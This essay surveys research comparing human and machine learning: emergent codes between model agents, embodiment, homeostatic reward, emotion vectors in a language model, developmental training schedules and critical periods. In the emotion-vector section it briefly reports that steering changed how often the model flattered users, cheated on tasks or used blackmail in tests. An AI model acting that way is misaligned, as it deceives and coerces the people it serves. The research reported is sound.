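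Models can also develop artificial languages in ways that people usually don't. In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), copies of Llama 3 learned made-up words for coloured shapes, used them with each other and passed them on through eight generations. The languages became more regular and easier to learn, as they do with people. But the words grew longer, and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%, so more of them were ambiguous. The researchers attribute this to the lack of pressure on memory, since the whole vocabulary fitted easily into the model's input. They didn't vary that pressure, and they acknowledge that always choosing the most probable next token may have encouraged repetition.

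Shared memory can make structure in a code unnecessary. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.4 mini copies invented codes for eight objects. Pairs in which both copies could read a public table of successful signals did best in the main comparison, reaching 83% accuracy by the end, but their codes had no compositional structure on average. Some pairs with private memory developed a little structure, though not consistently. With only eight objects to name, a list of arbitrary signals is adequate.

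A stricter limit produced more elaborate codes in *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026). One agent could see the symptoms of a fictional alien patient, and another knew the treatments. The agents wrote ordinary English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but those based on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 often invented codes when they had only 150 and could confer between rounds. One message, "@L12gA", meant a gentle tone at all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Many of the codes had reusable parts, and agents could often understand new combinations. People would struggle to read the codes, even though the agents had no reason to hide anything. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that models often understood one another's codes better than people did.

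Both the tight character limit and the chance to confer mattered. Agents under the tight limit mostly failed when they could not confer. Two weaker open models stayed close to English under every condition. The character limit has much the same effect as the effort of speaking, but only on models able to agree on a new code.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and sent messages such as "P7?" to ask about terms they couldn't work out. Some codes were much easier to pick up than others. With a newcomer, one GPT-5.4 pair's success rate rose from 85% to 97% of rounds, while one Opus pair's fell from 94% to 55%. Even Llama 3.3, which had failed to invent a code, learned some of Sonnet's.

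The researchers conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. Invention and learning from others are two of them, but culture accumulates only if improvements build up over many replacements, and each pair in the study had only one. The newcomers had to learn from examples solely because the researchers withheld the earlier discussions. In ordinary use, a developer could paste those discussions into the newcomer's input.

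## A body that must be moved and kept alive

Writers on AI use "embodiment" for several things that can occur separately: learning through senses and actions, moving a body that has mass, and keeping a body alive. A model trained on photographs has something like sight but never moves. A delivery robot has to move its own weight, but someone can recharge it after its battery runs down, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies. These conditions may explain different human traits, from the meanings of words to hunger and emotion.

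### Learning about flowers from text

A person learns what a flower is partly by smelling and touching flowers, while a language model mostly reads about them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models rate about 4,442 English words to see how much this difference matters. The human ratings came from two existing surveys. One asked for judgements such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. The other asked how much people experience it through each of six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

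Two people don't agree perfectly either, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no sign that it did.

| Kind of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or action | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Actions | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

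Xu and colleagues suggest that actions may be hardest because people seldom describe them in writing, or because understanding them depends more on having a body.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. The models trained on images improved most on ratings that correlate with sight in people, such as how easy a thing is to picture, and they also improved on touch. How strongly a rating correlated with sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. But the models in each pair also differ in other ways. Something besides images must have helped GPT-4, because it closed nearly all of GPT-3.5's large gap with people on taste, which has almost no correlation with sight.

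These ratings test a model's knowledge of people. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how much it experienced a word through a sense or an action, it kept responding that it had no body, so they asked how much humans experience the word that way.

A model can have this knowledge without using it as people do. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensations and actions, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. The models gave more word associations than people and fewer emotions. Across 293 words, the best model's mix of answers correlated with the human mix at only 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did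 no better. Yet when the models rated words directly on similar dimensions, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level.

Text can evidently teach a model which ideas involve the body or the emotions, but models don't bring up those ideas as readily as people do. The models' lists were also far more similar to one another than to the human lists, which may reflect shared training data and similar finetuning. The study can't show whether a body would close the gap, since none of the models had one.

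### Does understanding need a body?

The philosopher Anthony Chemero believes that language models differ in kind from human minds. *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023) argues that a science of the mind has to study people as embodied, social animals in a material and cultural world. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), Chemero adds that language models need much more training than people and "don't actually know what the things they say mean". The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* gives the example of a paper sandwich wrapper. Someone who has handled one knows its feel and weight, so they can see that it could also be scrunched into a ball or used to cover their hair.

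Some researchers reply that language can substitute for a body. Xu and colleagues point to people born with little or no sight, who understand colour words much as sighted people do. This only partly supports the reply, because blind people still have their other senses. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* makes a more radical reply, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. It argues that understanding is something we attribute to others based on their behaviour, because doing so helps us predict what they will do next. If so, when a model behaves as if it understands wrappers, we have the same grounds for saying it does as we would with a person.

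The wrapper is no longer a good test, because a current language model can easily list unusual uses for one. Chemero's point about the amount of training holds up better, but Griffiths's account of evolution and learning as two loops explains it without mentioning bodies.

### Gaits and the cost of moving

Noise in muscles helps explain why people reach smoothly for a cup. How animals walk and run seems to depend more on energy, because moving a heavy body uses a lot of it.

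Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated bodies to get through obstacle courses with a reward that was mostly for moving forward. For a four-legged body it was

r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

where v is forward speed, n measures how upright the body is, and the last term is a small charge for the forces at the joints. The bodies learned to jump over gaps and steer around walls, although the reward didn't mention either. A humanoid body with 28 degrees of freedom also learned to cross the courses, but its gait differed from one training run to the next and often looked odd. Some of these gaits worked equally well, so getting forward did not by itself select one way of moving.

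Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, charged a four-legged robot for energy. They trained its controller in simulation with the reward

r = r_forward − 0.04 Σ τᵢωᵢ + r_alive

Here τᵢ is the turning force of motor i and ωᵢ is its speed. Their product is the power the motor delivers, summed over all 12 motors. The first term penalises departures from a target speed, and the last is a bonus for staying upright. With a target of 0.375 metres per second, the robot walked, putting down one foot after another. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together. At 1.5 it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air. Horses and sheep go through a similar sequence as they speed up. The gaits also worked on the real robot.

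When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty, every controller made the robot tap its feet rapidly, which wastes energy and could burn out real motors. This experiment isolates the effect of one added constraint, which a comparison with the bodies of Heess and colleagues can't do because those differed in many other ways. Natural gaits also required uneven ground. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits even with the energy penalty. A single controller trained on all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot, and the researchers had to start its training with examples from the three separate controllers.

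To compare the robot with animals of other sizes, they used the Froude number

F = v² / (gh)

where v is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the hip. The robot trotted at 0.32 and bounced at 1.11, while sheep change to these gaits at 0.30 and 1.10. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the robot's three speeds. The better evidence is that each speed produced a suitable gait.

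Engineers can also get natural gaits by imitation. According to *NaviGait* (2025), they commonly reward two-legged robots for reproducing recorded human movements. These recordings pass on the results of human constraints, much as text does for a language model, but those results may not suit the system that learns from them. Fu and colleagues point out that a copied gait can look realistic and still waste energy in a robot with a different body.

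Most current methods for training humanoid robots to walk reward a mixture of speed, stability, safety, energy use and quality of motion, according to *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026). *ECO* (2026) adds that the energy penalty often does little to reduce excessive force, because developers don't want it to interfere with the main goal. When a humanoid robot walks like a person, the resemblance may therefore come more from recordings of people than from the robot's own need to save energy.

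### Hunger as a distance

A body also has to stay alive, which requires homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as temperature and stored energy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of the body instead. Each quantity has a set point, its ideal level. The animal's drive, D, measures how far its body is from the set points, and an action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

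reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal's energy store has a set point of 100, its drive is the distance from that point, and its reward is the reduction in drive. If the store is at 60, a meal worth 30 raises it to 90. The distance falls from 40 to 10, so the reward is 30. If the store is at 95, the same meal raises it to 125. The distance rises from 5 to 25, so the reward is −20. The animal therefore learns to stop eating when it is nearly full.

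This version explains satiety but not the effect of hunger on the value of food, since the meal brings 30 at any level below 70. For that, the drive has to grow faster than the distance. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n is larger than m, which is larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its distance. The table shows what the meal is worth under each rule.

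| Energy before the meal | Fixed reward | Reward from plain distance | Reward from squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 2,700 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 80 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 95 | 30 | −20 | −600 |

Different needs also compete. If the animal at 60 is also short of water by 50, the formula cuts the value of the meal from 1,500 to about 466, because eating does nothing for the water shortage, which is the larger problem. Real animals behave similarly. For instance, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

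The same curve makes an animal cautious. At 60, a sure meal of 20 brings a reward of 1,200, while a coin toss between a meal of 40 and nothing brings 800 on average. Khaw and colleagues traced caution about money to noise in the brain, but this caution about food would remain without that noise, because one severe shortage is worse than several mild ones.

A fixed reward produces none of these traits. A language model that gets one point for every correct proof gets as much for the thousandth as for the first, and a shortage of something else doesn't change the point's value. Adding a target is not enough to produce the traits either. Fu's robot lost reward for going too fast or too slowly, but speed is not a supply that gets used up, so the robot's past did not change the value of its next step. Developers could give an AI system a supply that runs down and can be refilled, and it might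 then show something like satiety without a living body.

### Staying away from the edge

Maximising reward keeps the body stable only if the animal values early rewards more than late ones. Let each step of delay multiply a reward by γ, a number below 1. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step and so on, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all the later drives small. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last, whatever happens in between. An animal could nearly starve at midday without losing any total reward if it ate by evening. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that some impatience is necessary for staying healthy. AI developers often discount rewards too, for reasons unrelated to health, so this kind of impatience doesn't depend on having a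 body.

An animal can't learn where the lethal limits are by crossing them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from the set point and didn't know which actions were good. Each action moved them one unit up or down. A long run in one direction is unlikely by chance, and an agent that turns back has already learned that the outward steps were punishing. In a million steps, one agent never went more than 40 units from the set point.

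This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Among 100,000 simulated agents, the largest distance was 61, so a lethal limit at 50 would have killed at least one. The agents could also move only one unit at a time, whereas a single bite of a poisonous mushroom can be fatal. Gradual learning explains caution about hunger or cold better than it explains caution about sudden dangers, which more likely comes from inherited fear.

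Learning also lets an animal act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. According to the theory, the animals learned to warm up in advance because this keeps their temperature closer to normal when the alcohol takes effect.

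The brain seems to treat food and drink as rewarding before they take effect in the body. Thirsty animals learned to work for water by mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food or drink will help. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener without calories.

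Keramati and Gutkin chose n and m to produce several of the patterns they set out to explain, so those patterns support the theory only modestly. A better test is the theory's prediction that a portion's value rises with its size, then falls once the portion would carry the animal past its set point. Earlier models that multiply portion size by degree of hunger predict a steady rise.

### Whether feeling depends on a living body

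Keramati and Gutkin's agents stop eating when they are full, but few people would say the agents feel full. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks feelings are how a living body's regulation appears in the mind. An animal that feels hunger or pain, for example, can tell that something is going wrong. In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, because they thought a machine needs something at stake before it can have anything like feelings. Anil Seth, also a neuroscientist, thinks emotions are the brain's best guesses about the body's condition, made in order to control the body. He doubts that ordinary computers could be conscious, partly because life involves regulation even within single cells, while software is separate from the machine that runs it.

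If they are right, a language model has no feelings, because it has no body whose condition could get better or worse. But even if people have feelings because of bodily regulation, feelings might also arise in other ways.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away, protect the injured part and avoid whatever caused the injury in future. Anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or chips. A functionalist can agree with Damasio that feelings regulate something and still hold that a program could do the regulating.

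A common reply is that a simulated body wouldn't feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and the two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like the storm or the calculation. Observing behaviour can't settle the question, because both sides can accept the same observations.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

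Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something that plays the role of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. They averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. After removing patterns that also varied in neutral text, they had one direction of activity, or vector, for each emotion.

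The vectors responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for example, activity along the vectors changed with the dose while the rest of the message stayed the same.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affected the model's choices. They offered it pairs of activities, such as putting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people, and used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as chess organisations do for players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). Next, they added a vector to the model's activity while it read about some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo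 scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. The vectors also changed how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or used blackmail in tests.

A system without a body can therefore have internal states that shape its choices much as emotions shape a person's. This is evidence against the view that such influence requires bodily regulation. Damasio's and Seth's claims are about feeling, so they aren't affected, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply subjective experience. Human text is also an obvious source of these states.

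The vectors also differ from hunger, which lasts until an animal eats, even if nothing around it has to do with food. The vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, which may belong to a character in a story, and the researchers found no lasting activity that represented an emotional state of the assistant's own. The model may still keep track of an emotion by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

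Sofroniew and colleagues expect language models to have learned concepts of hunger and tiredness too, but the assistant rarely expresses these outside role play. To find out what bodily regulation contributes, researchers could train agents on homeostatic rewards without any human text, then look for internal states that last as long as a need does and affect many choices at once.

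## Slow growth and a long childhood

A human body takes nearly two decades to finish growing, and a child has to learn with whatever senses, memory and muscles it has at the time. A gazelle can run shortly after birth, but most babies can't walk until about their first birthday. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) reports that newborns' sight is typically worse than 20/600, so they have to be within 20 feet of something to see the detail that an adult with normal sight sees from 600. The review *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* adds that newborns need more contrast than adults, and that their sight keeps sharpening until age three or four. Working memory grows quickly between about two and seven, then more slowly, and reaches its adult level at around 15.

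An ordinary artificial network has all its units from the start of training and receives sharp pictures or long texts immediately. It may lack something useful if immaturity helps children learn, rather than being only a drawback of growing.

### The gap in training data

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Thamma and Heilbron estimate that a child has heard 100 million words by about age 12, ten times as many as in the first few years. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. An English token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard. Qwen3's training data would amount to more than 450,000 years of uninterrupted speech, by the same conversion that put GPT-3's at over 5,000 years.

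This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency. Qwen3's data include computer code and text in more than 100 languages, and much of the rest presumably contains facts that no child knows. Children can also see and handle the things people talk about, and they inherit brains that evolved to learn. *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition* (Mita, Yoshida and Oseki, 2025) cites a fairer estimate from 2023, that language models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as people to match them on many tests.

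### Starting small

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages well partly because they can hold so little in mind, an idea known as "less is more". Suppose a phrase has three parts and describes a scene with three features, and any combination of parts might stand for any combination of features. There are seven combinations of each, so someone who remembers everything has 49 possible pairings to consider. A child who catches one part and one feature has only one pairing to consider. It will often be wrong, but over many phrases the right pairings should come up most often.

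Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments seemed to confirm the idea. Elman trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word in an invented language with nested clauses. The networks failed when they were trained on both simple and complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences, or when he wiped their memory every few words and gradually lengthened the interval.

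Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce this advantage in 1999. Their networks learned similar languages without starting small. When the researchers made the languages more like English, by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made the networks learn less well.

Mita and colleagues returned to the idea with a small transformer that learned from 5 million words of speech to children. They lowered the attention score of each earlier word by m times its distance, and reduced m with every pass through the data:

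m_t = m₀rᵗ

Here t is the number of passes and r is a number below 1. If m₀ = 1 and r = 0.6, the penalty at first cuts the weight, relative to the current word, of a word ten places back to about 1/22,000 of what it would be without the penalty. After ten passes, the word keeps 94% of that weight.

The researchers tested whether the models preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair. Accuracy was 56.5% with no limit on memory, 56.8% with a fixed limit and 62.2% with a limit that relaxed along the human curve of memory growth. Relaxing the limit at a steady pace gave 61.6%, so following the human curve hardly mattered. Results varied widely by type of sentence. On words such as "ever", which fit only in certain sentences, accuracy rose from 54% to 85%. On sentences that leave out a repeated word, it fell from 73% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. None of the models learned to make verbs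 agree with their subjects.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, tried the same kind of distance penalty on other data and found that relaxing it did not improve grammar. They did find a gain with a different limit, a forgetting gate. The network learns to give each word a number between 0 and 1, and an earlier word's weight is multiplied by the numbers of all the words since. Three words at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 would reduce that weight to about 41% of its original value. By the fourth pass through the data, models whose forgetting gradually weakened had overtaken every model with a fixed limit or no limit. Models whose forgetting gradually strengthened did worse than those whose forgetting stayed the same.

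The gap between the weakening and the strengthening models is the best evidence that the order matters, because they went through the same range of limits in opposite directions. But Bu and colleagues scored the fixed models only after the last pass, so those models may have done better earlier. A growing memory may help small networks with some parts of grammar, but it isn't necessary, since large language models learn grammar well with full access to their input from the start.

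### Learning to see through a blur

The case for immaturity is stronger in vision. Children who have surgery for congenital cataracts late often have lasting trouble recognising faces. The usual explanation is that they missed a period when the brain needed visual input. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang et al., 2018) suggests that their first view of the world may instead have been too sharp. Newborns have blurry vision, so they can't make out the details of a face and have to combine information from a large part of it, which is also how adults tell faces apart. Children who have surgery late skip this stage because their eyes have already matured.

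*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports experiments with networks trained on photographs of faces. Some networks saw blurred pictures first and sharp ones later, some saw them in the opposite order, and some saw only sharp ones. Blurred pictures made units in the first layer respond to larger areas, and the networks that went from blurred to sharp performed best across different levels of blur. The result for colour was similar, as networks that started with grey pictures were less affected by later changes in colour. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, found that early blur also helped networks learn categories of objects.

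There is also some evidence that seeing too early can do harm. Babies born extremely early often have trouble perceiving motion later, even without known damage to the brain or eyes. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* suggests that unusually early visual input contributes to this. The National Eye Institute, which funded Vogelsang's study, says premature babies might benefit from muffled sound like that in the womb.

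In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated more of childhood by fitting 25 years of visual development into one training run. Sharpness, sensitivity to contrast and colour vision all improved during the run as they do in people. They then tested the networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, adults choose the shape about 96% of the time and four-year-olds 90%. An ordinary network chose it 34% of the time, while networks with a simulated childhood chose it 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the settings. The network that chose shape 70% of the time was also slightly better than the ordinary one at naming objects in normal photographs, but the one that chose it 83% of the time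 was about four percentage points worse.

Most of the effect came from contrast, although earlier studies had concentrated on blur. Poor sensitivity to contrast alone raised the preference for shape from 34% to 73%, while blur alone raised it to 41%. Each figure comes from a single network. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development, the preference for shape was weaker, so the order also contributed.

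However, a network can also learn to rely on shape without a childhood-like stage, through training on pictures with altered textures, though in Lu's tests such a network still grouped pictures by their background when a shape was hidden in a scene. Networks may also need some blurred pictures later in training to keep what they learn from early blur. Raj and Gandhi trained networks for 200 passes through a set of small pictures, with strong blur for the first 13 passes, weaker blur for the next 27 and none for the rest. The networks soon lost their ability to handle blurred pictures, so they mixed some back in. This schedule reduced errors on distorted pictures by up to 8.3%, but slightly reduced accuracy on clean ones.

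### Exploring while young

The psychologist Alison Gopnik sees childhood as a period for exploration. Anyone who faces similar choices repeatedly has to decide between the best option they know and one that might be better. Griffiths explains that information is worth more when there are more chances left to use it. People should therefore explore most when they are young, and a species that lives longer should explore for longer.

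Suppose that a known option always pays 0.6, while an unknown one pays a fixed amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trying the unknown option pays 0.5 on average, so it costs 0.1 at once. There is a 60% chance that it turns out worse, in which case the person goes back to the known option. There is a 40% chance that it turns out better, and then it pays 0.8 on average. Each later round is therefore worth

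0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

which is 0.08 more than before. With n rounds left, including the current one, the average gain from trying the unknown option is

0.08(n − 1) − 0.1

The gain from trying is −0.02 with two rounds left, 0.06 with three, and 3.82 with 50, so trying is worthwhile when at least three rounds remain. A child has many rounds left, and parental care makes failed experiments less harmful.

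Experiments that Gopnik, Griffiths and others published in 2014 fit this account. Four- and five-year-olds and university students had to work out which objects made a machine light up. The children were better at learning the unusual rule that the machine needed a combination of objects. The students tended to assume that a single object was enough, even when the evidence was against it. They may have been relying on experience, which usually serves adults well.

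AI training offers even more reason to explore, because every copy of the finished model can use what one run discovers. But the usual update in reinforcement learning only makes high-scoring attempts more likely, which can leave a model repeating the first method that works. Developers therefore often add exploration, for example by rewarding varied attempts, and may reduce it as training goes on. The early, more exploratory part of training is then a counterpart to childhood, on a schedule the developers choose.

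A trained model's weights don't change with age, so we shouldn't expect it to become less curious over months of use. An agent with a fixed number of attempts might still explore first and later stick with what worked best, if training rewarded its total score across all attempts. It wouldn't need a childhood to do this, but it would need some indication of how many attempts were left.

### Critical periods in vision

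Some kinds of learning are hard after a critical period early in life. If a kitten has one eye covered during the first few months, that eye may never see well. One explanation is that a biological timetable reduces plasticity, which is how easily experience changes the brain. Another is that learning itself makes later change harder. Artificial networks have no biological timetable, so researchers can use them to test the second explanation.

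Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated cataracts by blurring the pictures used to train networks. They shrank the pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the detail. Each network trained on the blurred pictures for a varying number of passes, then on clear ones for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and it made up to three times as many errors as a network trained only on clear pictures.

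The lasting harm depended on the type of deprivation. Networks recovered completely from a period with upside-down pictures, much as adults can adapt to glasses that invert their view. Random noise did less lasting harm than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but learns from blur that pictures have no fine detail. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reports critical periods even in networks whose units only pass on weighted sums.

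The damage may be easier to reverse than these experiments suggest. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect in a network whose learning rate, the step size α in gradient descent, fell by 3% with each pass. After 140 passes, the steps were 1.4% of their original size. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to clear pictures removed almost all of the lasting damage. A falling learning rate can't be the only cause, because Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant one. But Pawlak's result shows that "permanent" damage in a network can depend on a setting that an engineer can change.

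Early blur improved some networks and damaged others partly because the researchers measured different things. Achille and colleagues measured accuracy on clear pictures, while Raj and Gandhi found the main benefit on distorted ones. Raj and Gandhi also reduced the blur gradually and ended it after 40 passes, about when blur began to do lasting harm in Achille's networks. A baby's sight also improves gradually, whereas an untreated cataract keeps the input poor.

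### Critical periods in language

Two patterns suggest a critical period for language. People who start a second language later in life usually learn it less well, especially its pronunciation. Adults who emigrate seldom lose their first language completely, but children can. Some people born in Korea and adopted in France as children no longer recognised Korean as adults, even though a few had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

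Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both patterns in two kinds of transformer with 125 to 137 million weights. Some models learned German or Finnish first and English later. Others learned both languages from the start. The models made six passes through 600 million tokens of text in each language.

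The models showed neither pattern. Models that started English later learned it as well as or better than models trained on it from the beginning. Models trained on English first quickly forgot most of it once the English training stopped. Increasing the training to 48 passes per language did not reduce this forgetting.

The researchers then reduced the models' plasticity on purpose. When the second language began, they added a penalty on changes to the weights that the first language relied on. Up to a constant factor, the loss was

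L_total = L_second + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the first language, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the model's predictions depended on it. With a suitable λ, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well, so a single loss of plasticity can produce both human patterns.

Each model without this penalty started its second language with a new optimizer, the part of the training program that determines the size of each update. This may have restored plasticity in much the same way as Pawlak's reset, which limits what can be concluded about these models from the experiment.

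Children first learn language from speech rather than text, so Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained networks on recordings of adults talking to young children in English, Japanese or French (*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*). The networks had to tell similar sounds apart, such as the vowels in "dig" and "dog". Again, starting the second language later did no harm and often helped. More training on the first language made the networks more prone to forgetting it, the reverse of what happens in people.

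Networks can nevertheless keep traces of a language they seem to have lost. Adults who were adopted from Korea and grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands relearn some Korean sounds faster than people who never heard Korean learn them. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) simulated such adoptions with speech recognition networks. One group was trained on German to basic proficiency, then only on French. Its German soon fell to the level of a network that ignored the sound and guessed from the preceding text, and its French became as good as that of networks trained only on French. Yet when the group was trained on German again, it needed 14% fewer steps to learn the language than the French-only networks did, and 13% fewer than networks that had started with English.

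The trace was mainly in the earliest layers, which process sounds before the network sorts them into speech sounds. When the researchers swapped these layers with those of a French-only network, most of the advantage disappeared. Changing an early layer can disrupt all the later layers that depend on it. Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate from falling, so a scheduled drop in plasticity can't explain the result.

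They present this as evidence that experience can produce critical-period effects without biological maturation. It is good evidence that early learning leaves lasting traces, but not that late learning is harder, because the networks that began with German learned French faster after the switch than new networks did.

### When networks stop learning

Networks can lose plasticity when they are trained on enough different tasks in succession. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. A network reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network without hidden layers. By then, many units no longer responded to anything and the weights had grown large. The researchers prevented most of the loss by continually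 giving a few of the least useful units new random weights.

This decline resembles ageing more than the end of childhood, because it built up over many tasks and did not follow the close of an early learning window. Most language models go through a few long stages of training on varied data, so they may never reach the point where learning becomes hard. Forgetting old skills is often a more immediate problem for them. Developers usually stop updating a model's weights once it goes into use, but the model can still learn from the text in its context window, and the developers can resume training at any time.

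### What needs a biological timetable

Constantinescu and colleagues distinguish two extreme claims about critical periods. The first is that every successful learner has them, and their language models are a counterexample. The second is that only innate limits can produce them. Achille's networks are a counterexample for vision, because early blur did them lasting harm even with a constant learning rate. The second claim remains open for language. Humans retain their first language but find a second difficult to learn, and none of the language models showed this pattern unless their plasticity was deliberately reduced.

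Early input therefore seems to have lasting effects because of learning itself, at least where later layers build on what the early ones have learned. We can expect these effects in AI systems too, although resetting the learning rate may undo much of the harm. Difficulty with new languages after an early window seems to require a separate loss of plasticity, which biology may cause in people and developers can impose on a model. Without that loss, a model that learns a second language late is more likely to lose its first.

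## The small capacity of the genome

A brain grows under instructions from the genome, the complete set of an animal's DNA. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, so each unit can store 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion units, or 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compared this with the information in a full list of the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. If each neuron makes 1,000 synapses, the list needs

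10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list doesn't include the strength of each synapse. Lennie's figure of 17,500 synapses per cortical neuron would widen the gap. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

A genome can hold a full list of the connections in a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million bits. Genomes can also evolve to be larger than ours. The marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size, which Zador takes as a hint that a small genome may have advantages. But even a genome 40 times larger than ours would be about 15,000 times too small to list a human brain's connections.

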